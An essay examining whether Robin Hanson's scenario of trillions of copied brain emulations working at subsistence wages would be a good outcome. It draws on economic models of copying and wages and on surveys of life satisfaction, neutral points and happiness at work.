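# Would a Malthusian population of brain emulations be a good outcome?

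## What is the scenario being judged?

A brain emulation is a software model of a particular human brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would. To make one, engineers would scan a brain finely enough to record its cells and the connections between them, then run a computer model that passes signals along the same connections. If each cell is modelled well enough, the emulation should respond to sights, sounds and questions much as the person did, so it could hold a conversation or do a job. Nobody has yet built one, for a human or any other animal. The American economist Robin Hanson has spent three decades working out how emulations would affect an economy, and he expects their population to grow until most of them earn little more than they need to pay for the computers they run on. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether that would be a good outcome.

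Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, likened emulation to porting software. A programmer who knows the language a program is written in can move it to a new machine without understanding how the program works. Similarly, engineers who understood brain cells could move a mind onto a computer without understanding how thinking comes about. Designing artificial intelligence is more like writing a new program. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as reproducing the internal causes of behaviour, at some chosen level of biological detail, as well as the behaviour itself. It gives the contrasting example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation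 would either have the memory or report that it had none.

An emulation would start out with a human being's tastes, griefs and need for company, so much of what people already know about good and bad lives would apply to its life too.

### Copying, speed and storage

Because an emulation is software, anyone with its file and a spare computer could copy it. The two minds would be identical at first, then diverge as their experiences differed. A copy of a contract lawyer would have the lawyer's skills from the start, without needing a childhood or schooling. The person copied, whether biological or already emulated, is called the original, and all the copies descended from one original form a clan.

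An emulation can also run faster or slower than a biological human. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) is the book-length treatment of the scenario, and "em" is Hanson's word for an emulation. He estimates that running costs rise in proportion to speed, over a range from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. His typical worker runs about a thousand times faster, so it lives through a year in under nine hours. Running slowly is cheap, so an emulation could retire on very small savings. Scott Alexander gives an example in his *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* (2016). Suppose the hardware costs $100 a year at normal speed and an emulation has saved $10. Running at a thousandth of normal speed costs ten cents a year, which one per cent interest on the savings would cover indefinitely. The retiree then lives through about a week every twenty years.

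Finally, the owner of a mind can save its state, restart it after an accident, or end it and free the hardware for something else. Because minds can also be copied, an owner can make a copy for one task and then end it. Hanson calls such a copy a "spur". Alexander gives the example of a surgeon whose state a hospital saves after one good night's sleep. The hospital starts a copy from that state at the beginning of the working day. When the copy tires, it finishes its current operation, the hospital deletes it, and a fresh copy takes the next patient, so none of the copies needs to sleep.

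### From a magazine article to a world

Hanson first set out the scenario in 1994 in the magazine *Extropy*, and he was optimistic about it. He thought wages would fall but total wealth would rise, and most emulations would value their lives even when those lives were hard or short. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, accepted much of the economics in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) but drew darker conclusions. He agreed that freely copying emulations would outgrow any economy and push average income towards subsistence, and he argued that competition might then remove whatever made the emulations worth caring about. They might hand over more and more of their mental functions to specialised modules until nobody conscious remained, or they might stay conscious but do nothing except "high-intensity drudgery". Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*,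 added that the market would favour clans whose members accept deletion for the good of the clan, since an employer could then run every worker at its peak and discard it afterwards. By the time Hanson published his book in 2016, the outline of the scenario was familiar, and the disagreement was over how to value it.

In the book, many billions of emulations, perhaps trillions, live in a few hot, dense cities made of computer racks and cooling pipes. They rarely see this hardware, because most of them work in virtual offices and spend their leisure in beautiful virtual places, without hunger, sickness or physical pain. Hanson guesses that they work twelve hours a day, measured in their own time, for a wage within about a factor of four of the cost of renting their hardware, because employers can keep copying willing workers until pay falls that far.

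Nearly all these workers are copies of very few people. Employers copy the best, and most wages go to about a thousand clans whose members are as able and driven as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions. Someone in this world would keep meeting the same personalities. At any moment, most of the population are short-lived copies, many doing tasks that take about an hour. Longer-lived workers lose mental flexibility after a few subjective centuries, then retire and run at slow speeds. The economy doubles every month or so, perhaps faster. The era may last only a year or two by the calendar, but a worker running at a thousand times human speed would experience that as a millennium or more.

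Biological humans have lost their jobs, but they own stakes in an economy that is growing extremely fast, and most live comfortably on their investments, away from the cities.

Hanson presents this as a forecast and assumes competitive markets with light regulation. He does not argue that anyone should bring it about, though he does describe how he thinks ems would see their own lives: "To most ems, it seems good to be an em." Alexander doubts that anyone can forecast a society in such detail. Hanson cites a 1900 article as a successful forecast, but Alexander counts only eight of its 28 predictions as even somewhat correct. This is a fair criticism of the book as a forecast, but it matters little to the ethical question, which depends only on the scenario's broad features: a huge population, copied from a few originals, working most of the time for pay near the cost of staying in existence.

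### Poor and badly off

*Welfare* is how well a life goes for the person living it. The *neutral level*, set at zero by convention, is the welfare at which a life is neither good nor bad for that person. A *life barely worth living* has welfare just above zero. A *population axiology* is a theory that ranks outcomes containing different numbers of people. We need one to judge this scenario because it differs from the present world in how many people exist as well as in how they fare, and a rule for sharing goods among a fixed group can't compare populations of different sizes. The best-known puzzle in population axiology is the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of excellent ones.

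Hanson's world has trillions of workers living at subsistence, but it fits that puzzle only if their lives are also barely worth living, which is a separate question. Let *c* be the yearly cost of keeping one worker running (chiefly hardware, energy and cooling), *y* what the worker earns in a year, and *w* the worker's welfare. An emulation is at subsistence when *y* is close to *c*, and its life is barely worth living when *w* is just above zero. At the same subsistence wage, *w* could also be high or well below zero.

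For a medieval peasant, poverty and physical suffering were hard to separate, because a bad harvest meant hunger, illness and dead children. An emulation whose wage covers its running costs can, as Hanson points out, be poor in the economist's sense without going hungry or falling ill. But a wage that only just covers the hardware leaves little for time off, as Alexander notes, and a worker with a perfect virtual body could still be bored, lonely or afraid.

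Part of the confusion comes from Hanson's original 1994 article, which imagines a lawyer deciding whether to let someone copy her. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life "worth living", meaning better to have existed than not. She judges that by whether the copy's income would cover some minimum standard of living. The wage floor in the article therefore depends partly on someone's opinion about which lives are worth having, whereas the benchmark in the book is the price of hardware. Even in the article, the floor depends on what the least demanding lawyer would accept, and she may be right about her copies' welfare or may just have low standards.

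### What the question takes for granted

This scenario rests on two philosophical assumptions. The first is that emulations are conscious. Hanson conceded that some people will doubt whether a brain model feels anything, and replied only that it must act as if it does, so many people will believe it. Bostrom sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon, but he would call a society with no conscious members "uninhabited", however rich and clever it was. If emulations felt nothing, they would have no welfare to assess, and the scenario would consist of some prosperous retired humans and many machines.

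The other assumption is that each distinct copy counts separately. Two copies of one lawyer, working on different contracts, each have their own life and welfare, however alike they are. Someone who thought near-duplicates add little or nothing would count far fewer people in Hanson's cities, perhaps closer to a thousand than a trillion. The assumption leaves open whether ending a short-lived copy is a death or something more like forgetting an afternoon.

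The scenario also assumes that somebody can build brain emulations, which we are still far from being able to do. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The clearest progress has been in mapping. Reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 in the first complete map of a worm's nervous system and costs roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes the largest whole-brain wiring map so far. The map covers the 166,700 neurons of a male fruit fly and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many.

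A wiring map is also far from an emulation. No one has recorded the individual signals of nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and researchers do not know which biological details a faithful model needs. In March 2026 the head of the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly (Andregg, 2026). According to the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026), the brain model in Eon's video only picked among commands such as "go forward" or "groom", and a ready-made body simulation that could already walk carried them out. A short script of rules would have produced much the same video.

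The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) estimates that one human emulation would probably need 10,000 to 40,000 top-end AI chips. At the middle of that range, the world's stock of such chips at the end of 2026 would be enough to run about 2,000 emulations. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is "likely a few decades" away.

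Hanson assumed that when emulations arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability. In the blog post *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he held that emulations would come first even if they took many centuries. In late 2026 that order looks wrong, since designed AI already does a great deal of skilled mental work and nobody has faithfully emulated even a worm. We can still ask whether the outcome would be good, because the value of a vast population of poor, copied workers does not depend on which technology came first. Hanson also argues in *Why Age of Em Will Happen* that his picture would stay relevant even if emulations earned only a tenth of the world's income.

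## Why would copying drive wages to subsistence?

Skilled workers earn good money today partly because they take years to train. A firm that wants another contract lawyer must hire one away from a rival or wait for one to finish law school. If lawyers were software, the firm could copy one as soon as it had a spare computer. Hanson argues that wages would then fall until they covered little more than the cost of that computer.

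### The lawyer and the lender

In Hanson's 1994 article, a lawyer who is already an emulation agrees to be copied if the copy's income would cover her minimum standard of living. She doesn't care whether more people like her exist. She would keep her job, spouse and paintings, and the copy would start with only her skills.

If contract lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy doesn't need savings. A lender can buy the computer, and the copy can repay the loan from its wages and still cover the minimum. Anyone with money to lend can therefore create a lawyer as an ordinary investment.

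Each new lawyer competes with those already working, so pay falls a little, but another loan still makes sense as long as pay stays above what some capable lawyer would accept for her copies. Hanson concedes that most emulations might refuse to take part, but a few willing ones are enough if they are too numerous to conspire to keep wages high, because their copies can fill the whole market. Pay for contract lawyers ends up near the lowest wage that any competent lawyer will accept. There are more lawyers than before, many of the earlier ones have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of those working are copies of one woman.

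Wages in other trades would also fall, though more slowly. If no emulation knew a trade, a copy could borrow money to pay for training as well as hardware. Hanson expected some delay while newcomers learned from their colleagues, and he thought a huge family of near-identical workers might do badly in creative jobs that need a variety of ideas.

In the lawyer's story, lenders make each copy because they expect a profit on it, so the population can grow large without anyone having to want a large population. Nor do emulations have to want copies of themselves. Bill Woolsey, a reader commenting on Econlib (2016), pointed out that they have no such urge, whereas Malthus's peasants multiplied because people like sex and want families. In an earlier Econlib discussion, Woolsey also complained that an emulation economy seemed to build computers and power plants just to house more emulations. Hanson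 replied that a subsistence economy mostly does produce what its workers need to subsist, which for emulations means computers, energy, cooling and so on.

### A worked example

Suppose *N* emulations work in an economy with a fixed amount of land, buildings and machinery. In a competitive market, employers pay each worker roughly what one more worker would add to output. That amount shrinks as more workers share the same land and machines. Let the yearly wage be 100,000 divided by the square root of *N*, and the yearly cost of running a worker be 100.

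| Workers | Wage per worker | Total pay | Income of the owners of land and machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 million | 10 million |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 million | 100 million |

With a hundred workers, a new copy costs 100 a year and earns almost 10,000, so lenders are eager to pay for one. Copying continues until there are a million workers and the wage is 100, when one more copy would earn slightly less than it costs.

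Total pay has risen a hundredfold, but each worker now earns a hundredth as much. The hundred original workers each had 9,900 a year left after running costs, and the million have nothing left. Adding up what each successive worker contributes gives a total output of 200,000 times the square root of *N*. Half of that goes to wages and half to the owners of land and machines, whose income also rises a hundredfold. This is why Hanson could say in 1994 that wages would fall while total wealth rose. He advised readers to move their savings into assets such as mutual funds and property, so that they would lose less when their wages collapsed.

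Suppose the price of hardware halves, so that a worker costs 50 a year to run. The million existing workers still earn 100, so each briefly has 50 to spare. But a new copy would also earn 50 more than it costs to run, so copying starts again and continues until there are four million workers earning 50 each. Total pay and the owners' income each double to 200 million, but each worker's wage again pays only for its computer.

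An invention that doubled everyone's productivity would have a similar effect. The wage would jump from 100 to 200, then fall back to 100 as the population quadrupled. In a Malthusian equilibrium, progress increases the number of workers but raises their wages only temporarily.

The figures are invented, and a different formula would give different populations. The result depends on each extra worker adding less as the workforce grows, and on people continuing to make copies whenever the wage exceeds a copy's cost.

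### Where copying stops

In the example, copying stops at a wage of 100 because that is what a worker costs. It could stop earlier if nobody suitable would let a copy live on so little. Suppose every capable lawyer insists that her copies earn at least 400. Copying then ends at 62,500 workers, each with 300 a year left after paying to stay in existence. Hanson calls this a *values limit*. At a *subsistence limit*, workers can't live on less, because a lower standard of living would reduce their output so much that they couldn't afford even that.

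Hanson thinks the values limit would hold if people's values stayed as they are now, because few people who would make productive emulations would work for subsistence pay. But he expects selection to weaken it over time. Suppose one lawyer in a thousand would accept a wage of 150 for her copies, while the rest insist on 400. Lenders would keep copying her after they stopped copying the others, until the workforce reached about 444,000 and the wage fell to 150. Nobody who insists on 400 would then have a job, so the average lawyer would accept much lower pay than before, even though no one had changed her mind.

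A copy starts with exactly the values of its original, whereas human parents pass on theirs unreliably. Lenders would also speed the spread of modest demands by looking for capable people who have them, since those people are the most likely to repay. Once copies of the least demanding person had taken over, values could still shift, but only as fast as copies changed with age and experience. Shared values among today's workers would therefore protect wages only if every capable person held to them, or if some authority stopped the exceptions from multiplying.

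Even so, Hanson doesn't expect workers to become as poor as possible. Selection over many rounds of copying would favour the lineages that earn the greatest long-term return on their money, including what they spend on new copies, training and leisure. An emulation that made copies just because it liked having them would become numerous for a while, then lose ground as its money ran out. Leisure can be a good investment. If an evening off costs 10 in idle hardware and adds 15 to the next day's output, a lineage that abolishes evenings off will lose to one that keeps them. If it adds only 5, evenings off will disappear. Workers at subsistence would keep only the comforts they need to work well, which could be quite a lot or very little.

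### Why the last two centuries are a poor guide

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population can grow faster than output, which drives wages down to subsistence. Since then, both population and wages have risen enormously. Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, wrote on Econlib in 2016 that for biological humans the Malthusian model had been "a colossal failure for centuries". But Caplan, one of the harshest critics of *The Age of Em*, conceded that the model would finally apply once minds could be copied like software.

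Bostrom explains why the model could fail for humans and still hold for emulations. Average income rises when output grows faster than population, as it has for a long time. Bostrom (2009) put world population growth at just over 1 per cent a year, against economic growth of about 3 per cent. Biology is one reason for the gap, since a couple can have at most about one child a year and the child takes about 15 years to mature.

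The other reason is that most people don't want anything like the largest possible family. Bostrom observes that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does. Evolution gave our ancestors desires that led to plenty of children in the world they lived in, but lead to small families in a world with birth control. Bostrom calls this an *evolutionary disequilibrium*, meaning that human preferences haven't adapted to present conditions. If conditions stayed the same for long enough, people who strongly wanted children, or strongly disliked birth control, would make up more and more of the population. The Hutterites, a religious group who reject birth control, have averaged about nine children per woman. Hanson points out that a few centuries is only about a dozen generations, so selection has had little time to work.

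A copied emulation is an adult from the start, so the population could double in days, and those most willing to copy themselves could come to outnumber everyone else just as quickly. Economic growth couldn't keep up forever. Bostrom calculates that even if we colonised space in every direction at the speed of light, resources would grow only with the square of time, whereas an unchecked population grows exponentially.

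The long rise in wages depended on slow reproduction and small families, so it is weak evidence that emulations would be rich, though this doesn't prove that they would be poor.

### Could anything hold wages up?

Copying would lower the pay of exceptional workers too. Great surgeons earn more than average ones today because there are so few of them, and copying would make them as plentiful as any other worker. *The Age of Em* therefore predicts that most of the extra pay for being clever or healthy would vanish, and that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors. A reader of *Ems Like Alters?*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, noted, however, that in Malthus's world landowners collected the surplus because land was the scarce input. In an emulation economy the scarce input might be the file of an outstanding mind, and whoever owned the file could charge for its use.

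Hanson's account of wages leaves room for clans to charge more than their copies cost. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he says that pay in each type of job must cover the hardware, a share of the training cost, and any extra needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. If training a surgeon cost a million and a clan made 100,000 copies, the training would add only 10 to the cost of each. The extra depends on how far the best clan is ahead of the next best, so two nearly equal clans can't charge much above cost.

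In a comment thread on Overcoming Bias, Hanson and his readers argue over how large the surplus would be and who would receive it. Hanson had estimated, based on present differences in wealth, that the best workers could afford about an extra hour of leisure a day. One reader objected that the surplus would belong to the clan, which might spend it on something else, and Hanson agreed that it wasn't obvious how the surplus would be used. So scarce talent could make the owners of a file rich without giving the copies any more leisure.

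A clan might also hold wages up by limiting how many copies it makes. In the worked example, a single clan that supplied every worker would profit most by stopping at 250,000 copies. Each copy would then earn 200 and cost 100, leaving the clan 25 million a year. But a rival clan with equally good workers could offer them at 199. Hanson's book explicitly assumes that emulations have not organised to avoid competing with one another.

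The clan's own members may also undercut it. Another reader in the thread argued that a copy facing deletion would always prefer to work for one cent less, and that a single defector could found a new clan of cheaper workers. Hanson answered that clans pay for training and marketing, so they would bind copies by contract to hand over part of their wages and refuse jobs that pay too little. Clans that failed to do this would go bankrupt. This is a good reason to expect wages to cover training as well as hardware, but a weaker one to expect clans to keep much beyond their costs, since any rival that had also covered its costs could charge less.

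A large gap between wages and running costs would also attract criminals. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson considers emulations that cost $10 a year to run when wages are $100. He thinks many people would be tempted to run hidden, enslaved copies, and that finding them might require inspecting everything that could house a computer. The temptation would be the same whether a clan or a law kept wages up.

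Caplan's main economic objection is to Hanson's prediction that the economy would double every month or so. Hanson gives two reasons for expecting such fast growth. Some 3D printers can already print about half their own parts in three days, so he estimates that factories could reproduce themselves within weeks or months. He also notes that growth sped up when farming replaced foraging, and again when industry replaced farming. Another jump of similar size would mean a doubling time of between a week and a month.

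On Econlib, Caplan replied that zoning, regulation, natural resources and the need for suitable locations would get in the way, and said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that similar obstacles must have stood in the way of earlier jumps in growth, and that people eventually overcame them. Caplan responded on Econlib that monthly doubling requires overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks". I think the evidence favors Caplan, because two earlier jumps are very little to extrapolate from and a self-copying printer still needs a site, a power supply and permission to build.

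Slower growth wouldn't keep workers above subsistence, though. Suppose permits and shortages hold the number of computers to 10,000. The wage is then 1,000, ten times the cost of running a worker. But many more than 10,000 copies could do the work, and each would rather run than stay in storage, so they bid up the rent on the computers until it takes nearly the whole wage. The computers' owners collect the difference. In another Econlib post, Caplan says he agrees almost completely with Hanson that intelligent machines would vastly outnumber humans and earn only subsistence.

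### What recent economics adds

Economists have recently studied a similar problem: what happens to human wages if artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do every job. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, uses a standard formula in which output depends on technology, labour and capital. The worked example above is a simple case of this formula. Machines that can replace any worker amount to a huge increase in the supply of labour, so wages fall if nothing else changes.

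But the new workers could build factories as well as work in them. If labour and capital both double, and nothing else is scarce, output doubles too and the wage stays the same. Barnett's argument for falling wages therefore depends on inputs that nobody can make more of, such as land. Better technology could offset that scarcity for a long time, and he thinks wages might rise for many years. He doubts that it could do so forever, because productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

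He also rejects the reply that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something. Comparative advantage means that people can gain by specialising and trading, but it doesn't guarantee that they will earn enough to feed themselves. In an economy of humans alone, starvation eventually shrinks the workforce and pushes wages back up. If machines can do the same work on less energy than a human needs, wages can settle below what a human needs to survive.

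Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds a better outcome for human workers. In his model, pay settles at or below the value of the computing power needed to replicate a person's work. Labour's share of national income shrinks towards zero, but total wages are at least as high as before AGI. He argues that workers could always produce things the old way as a group, so their combined wages can't fall below what they would earn that way.

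This works only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs, as Restrepo says. In the worked example, the first hundred workers couldn't go back to the old arrangement, because they would produce only 2 million a year between them, while the owners of the land and machines now collect 100 million from the crowded economy. Restrepo thinks such losses would be limited because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and he adds that wages and returns to land combined would still rise. The combined total also rises in the example, but workers who own no land are still worse off.

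Other models differ mainly in what stays scarce. In *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025), human wages tend to zero as the stock of AGI capital grows without limit. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows that when AI capital substitutes perfectly for labour, adding more of it lowers both the return on that capital and the wage. A lender paying for emulations would face the same falling return, so copying would stop once wages fell to the cost of hardware, and they would not reach zero. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), AI replaces some workers and complements others, and the pay of some complementary workers grows with output. Emulations could hardly rely on that exception, because they could do almost any job a human can, including the complementary ones.

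Restrepo's wage also has different consequences for an emulation than for a human. Suppose the computing power needed to do a lawyer's work rents for 100 a year. A human lawyer can earn up to 100 and spend it on food and housing, which may cost more or less than that. An emulated lawyer earns the same 100 but must spend all of it on the computer it runs on. If a specialised program could do the work on a computer that rents for 60, the wage would fall to 60 and the emulation could no longer pay for its computer.

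## Is a life at subsistence income barely worth living?

Economists can define subsistence without considering how people feel. *The Logic of the Malthusian*, which covers economies before 1800, defines subsistence income as the income at which a population's birth rate equals its death rate. Suppose a village gets clean water, so fewer people die at every level of income. The population grows, each family has less land, and income falls until births and deaths balance again, at a lower subsistence income than before.

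Emulations reproduce by copying, which stops when a worker earns about what its computer costs to rent. The rent is the same whether the worker is chatting with friends or frightened and alone. A life at subsistence is therefore barely worth living only if something other than income lowers its welfare to near zero.

Even in the past, people on similar incomes could live quite differently. In ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a historian of Rome imagines two households that both live on 3,000 calories. One has a terracotta roof, plenty of pottery and clean water from an aqueduct, while the other has a mud hut and no pottery, and fetches its water from a well. A basic Malthusian analysis treats the two households as the same.

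### Hanson's comfortable poverty

Hanson thinks emulations would resemble the household with the aqueduct. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson admits that poor emulations would spend much of their time working, but says they needn't suffer hunger, physical pain, sickness, grime, hard labour or "sudden unexpected death". Automation would leave them jobs that are at least modestly challenging. They would have excellent entertainment and could look forward to a comfortable retirement. Because nearly everyone would be poor, poverty would carry less stigma than it does in a rich country.

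Many comforts would cost an emulation almost nothing. It would feel hungry only if someone simulated an empty stomach. Pleasant surroundings would be cheap too, since a virtual park could be designed once and copied. A single graphics chip in a home computer can draw a detailed game world, whereas the emulated brain would probably need thousands of far more powerful chips. Convincing touch and taste would take more computing, but probably still a small fraction of what the brain needs.

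Emulations would also still get some rest, because tired workers make mistakes. Alexander's *Book Review* quotes Hanson as saying that mental performance falls by about 0.1 per cent for each minute of work and recovers by about 1 per cent for each minute of rest. At those rates, breaks would take up roughly a tenth of the working day, or 72 minutes in a twelve-hour day.

Hanson defended this picture in the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading-group post about a book by Bostrom, saying that an emulation's surroundings would look very luxurious to us. One reader replied that competition would eliminate anyone the luxury distracted from work. Hanson answered that luxurious surroundings need not be distracting, which seems right, since plenty of people work well in beautiful offices. Another reader objected that nice surroundings can give only so much pleasure, which is harder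 to answer. Ending hunger and grime removes some of what makes lives bad, but it doesn't give anyone friends or interesting work.

The point about stigma is also weaker than it looks. Employers would copy the most successful people, and the early copies would remember having been rich. An emulated surgeon who remembered owning a house by the sea might mind being poor even if all her colleagues were equally poor.

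### Hours, savings and the owner of the computer

Alexander agrees that emulations would have ample food and full employment, but notes that the same is true of *Brave New World*. He also describes how employers could give workers memories of time off while giving them little of it. Suppose one emulation spends every day on holiday. Each morning the employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for twenty-four hours, and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays and starts work in a good mood, yet 99.9 per cent of the emulations are working at any moment.

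Subsistence income also makes life insecure. A peasant in a bad year can wear old clothes and eat a bit less, but an emulation's main expense is the computer it runs on, and spending less on that means doing less work. Suppose the computer costs 100 a year at full speed, and pay for full-speed work falls from 100 to 90. If the emulation slows to half speed, it pays 50 and earns 45, so it still loses money. It can work longer hours, but once it has no leisure left, it needs savings, a loan or help from its clan to avoid having to stop running.

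Retirement may also be less secure than Hanson suggests. If the era lasts two calendar years, a retiree running at a thousandth of human speed would experience less than 18 hours of it, while the fast workers would live through two thousand years of politics. Political events in that time might wipe out the retiree's savings or data centre. Hanson told Caplan on Econlib that he could say little about what would happen after the era ended.

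An emulation also depends on whoever runs its hardware, who can decide what it sees, whom it meets, how fast it thinks and whether it runs at all. An Econlib reader asked why anyone would keep paying for an emulation that had stopped being useful, when we close programs we have finished with. Hanson replied that ownership doesn't always bring much control, as shareholders in large companies know, and that in many jobs workers learn useful things about customers and tools over time. Such learning gives employers a reason to look after experienced staff, but much less reason to look after a copy made for an hour's work.

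In the reading group, Hanson said that "having a low wage is just not like being a slave", and pointed out that most poor people in history weren't even employees. But many of them farmed for themselves, whereas an emulation that leaves its employer still has to find someone who will rent it a computer.

### The appeal to history

Hanson also tells readers frightened by subsistence wages that it is "worth remembering" how normal such wages are. He says that almost every animal that has ever lived has in effect earned them, as did almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, and that about a billion people still do. Caplan replies that middle-class parents who learned their child would earn a subsistence wage would feel even worse if they were told that this was no big deal because nearly every animal in history has had the same fate.

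Hanson protested that "worth remembering" doesn't mean "don't worry". Caplan didn't accept this, and accused Hanson of presenting the scenario favourably and then, when challenged, claiming he was only trying to describe the future accurately.

Caplan is right that the history isn't reassuring by itself, because a fate can be both common and terrible. Hanson would also need to show that most of those earlier lives were worth living, which is very doubtful for animals, since so many die soon after birth. But the parents' horror doesn't show that the child's life would be bad. They are comparing it with a middle-class life, and a life can be much worse than that and still be well worth living.

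The history is also less uniform than Hanson suggests. ACOUP argues that farming populations grew so slowly that a plague, an invasion or a better farming technique often arrived before they reached the limit of their land. Many populations therefore had land to spare for centuries at a time. Emulations could multiply to their own limit within days, so they might spend more of their history at subsistence than our ancestors did. But our ancestors' poverty brought hunger and disease, which emulations would escape. These differences make it hard to infer much about the welfare of emulations from that of the average peasant.

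### People who live well on very little money

Surveys of poor people alive today are more useful. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 2,966 people at 19 sites in 18 countries. Most lived by farming, fishing, herding or foraging, and many were Indigenous. Researchers asked each person, in the local language, to rate their satisfaction with their life from 0 to 10.

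The average answer was 6.8, although estimated incomes at most sites were below $1,000 per person a year. Four sites averaged above 8. In the Gallup World Poll, no country with a GDP per person below $4,500 averaged more than 5.5, and only countries above $40,000 averaged more than 7. Part of this gap comes from the wording of the questions. Gallup asks people to place themselves on a ladder between the worst and best possible lives, which tends to produce lower answers, by 0.3 to 1 point in the comparisons that Galbraith and colleagues describe. That difference is too small to explain the highest scores.

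Within the study, differences in household wealth accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Wealth and village together accounted for 35 per cent. River-dwellers in the Brazilian Amazon, who owned about $230 of goods each, averaged 8.4, while Mongolians in China's Ordos Desert, who owned nearly twenty times as much, averaged 5.3.

*Happy just because*, a similar study of three Indigenous societies, found lower life satisfaction, only slightly above neutral. It warns that Western ideas of happiness may not translate well. In the larger study, the average at the poorest site, in Zimbabwe, was 5.1.

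These results are good evidence that people with tiny cash incomes need not live miserable lives. They are weaker evidence about people who have to buy everything they use. In an earlier survey of 33 similar communities, cited by Galbraith and colleagues, cash income from wages and business was $505 per adult, but total income was $1,852 once crops, livestock and forest goods were included. An emulation at subsistence has to pay for the computer that runs it, and its wages are usually its only income.

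The interviews also covered only heads of households, so they left out children and everyone who had died young. A similar survey of emulations might cover experienced workers and miss the short-lived copies, who would make up most of the population.

The study neither supports nor refutes Hanson's claim about stigma. The researchers tested whether people feel worse when their neighbours are richer, but their estimates were too imprecise to tell.

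### Where people put zero

To judge whether a life rated 5.1 out of 10 is worth living, we need to know which score counts as neutral. Some researchers have tried asking people. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight results, all converted to a 0–10 scale.

| What the survey asked about | Neutral point | People asked |
|---|---|---|
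| The level at which life is worse than dying | 0.56 | 70 in Ghana and Kenya |
| The level at which life is no longer worth living | 1.26 | 79 in the UK |
| Trade-offs between length and quality of life | 2.00 | 75 in the UK |
| Policies that save people from dying | 2.39 | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK |
| The level at which they would rather be alive than dead | 2.49 | 35, probably in the UK |
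| Policies that save people from non-existence | 2.54 | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK |
| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 5.30 | 128 in the UK |
| The lowest acceptable level for living another year | 6.05 | 101, probably in the UK |

The average neutral point is 2.82, but the spread matters more because it changes how we interpret the same people's answers. If the neutral point is 2.82, the average person at all 19 sites has a life worth living. If it is 5.30, the averages at two sites fall below neutral and two more are exactly neutral. If it is 6.05, the averages at seven sites fall below neutral.

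Dupret and Plant explain why it is hard to choose a neutral point. Putting it at 5 implies that it would be bad to extend many people's lives. Putting it at 0 implies that no life could be bad, even one of constant agony, because nobody can give an answer below 0. Any number in between avoids both problems but looks arbitrary.

The right neutral point may also depend on what welfare is. If welfare is happiness, a life is neutral when the person is on average neither happy nor unhappy, which is probably the middle of a happiness scale. If welfare is satisfaction with one's life, people may be entitled to decide for themselves where neutral is. Dupret and Plant suggest that the two could be compatible, because someone who rates their life satisfaction 2 out of 10 might be about neutral for happiness.

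Since emulations would start as copies of human minds, they would probably answer such questions much as their originals would. But a person asked about dying may be thinking of their children, their unfinished plans or their fear of death. Those are reasons to keep living, but they may not be reasons to create a new copy. Copies of a thousand unusually driven people might also answer quite differently from a sample of the British public.

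### How people feel at work

If emulations spend most of their waking lives working, it matters how work feels. In *Are You Happy While You Work?*, Bryson and MacKerron (2013) used a smartphone app to ask people in the UK, at random times, how happy and relaxed they felt and then what they were doing. Their main analysis uses 1.3 million responses from 20,946 people with jobs.

Of the 40 activities on the list, work was the second worst for happiness. It lowered happiness by about 5 points out of 100, after allowing for anything else people were doing at the same time. Only being ill in bed was worse, lowering happiness by about 20 points.

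On average, people scored about 69 out of 100 for happiness when they weren't working and about 61 when they were. Someone awake for sixteen hours a day would therefore average about 65 if they worked eight hours, 63 if they worked twelve, as Hanson expects emulations to, and 61 if they worked all sixteen. On these figures, moving from an ordinary working day to an emulation's lowers average happiness by only about two points.

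The true loss of happiness would probably be larger. The same workers disliked working on weekday evenings and weekends nearly 50% more than working during normal hours, and someone who works twelve hours every day also has less time for the friendships that make the remaining hours enjoyable. The workers sampled were young and had about twice the typical household income, so they probably had better jobs than most people. The scale ran from "not at all" happy to "extremely" happy, so 50 isn't necessarily neutral, and 61 may be less happy than it sounds.

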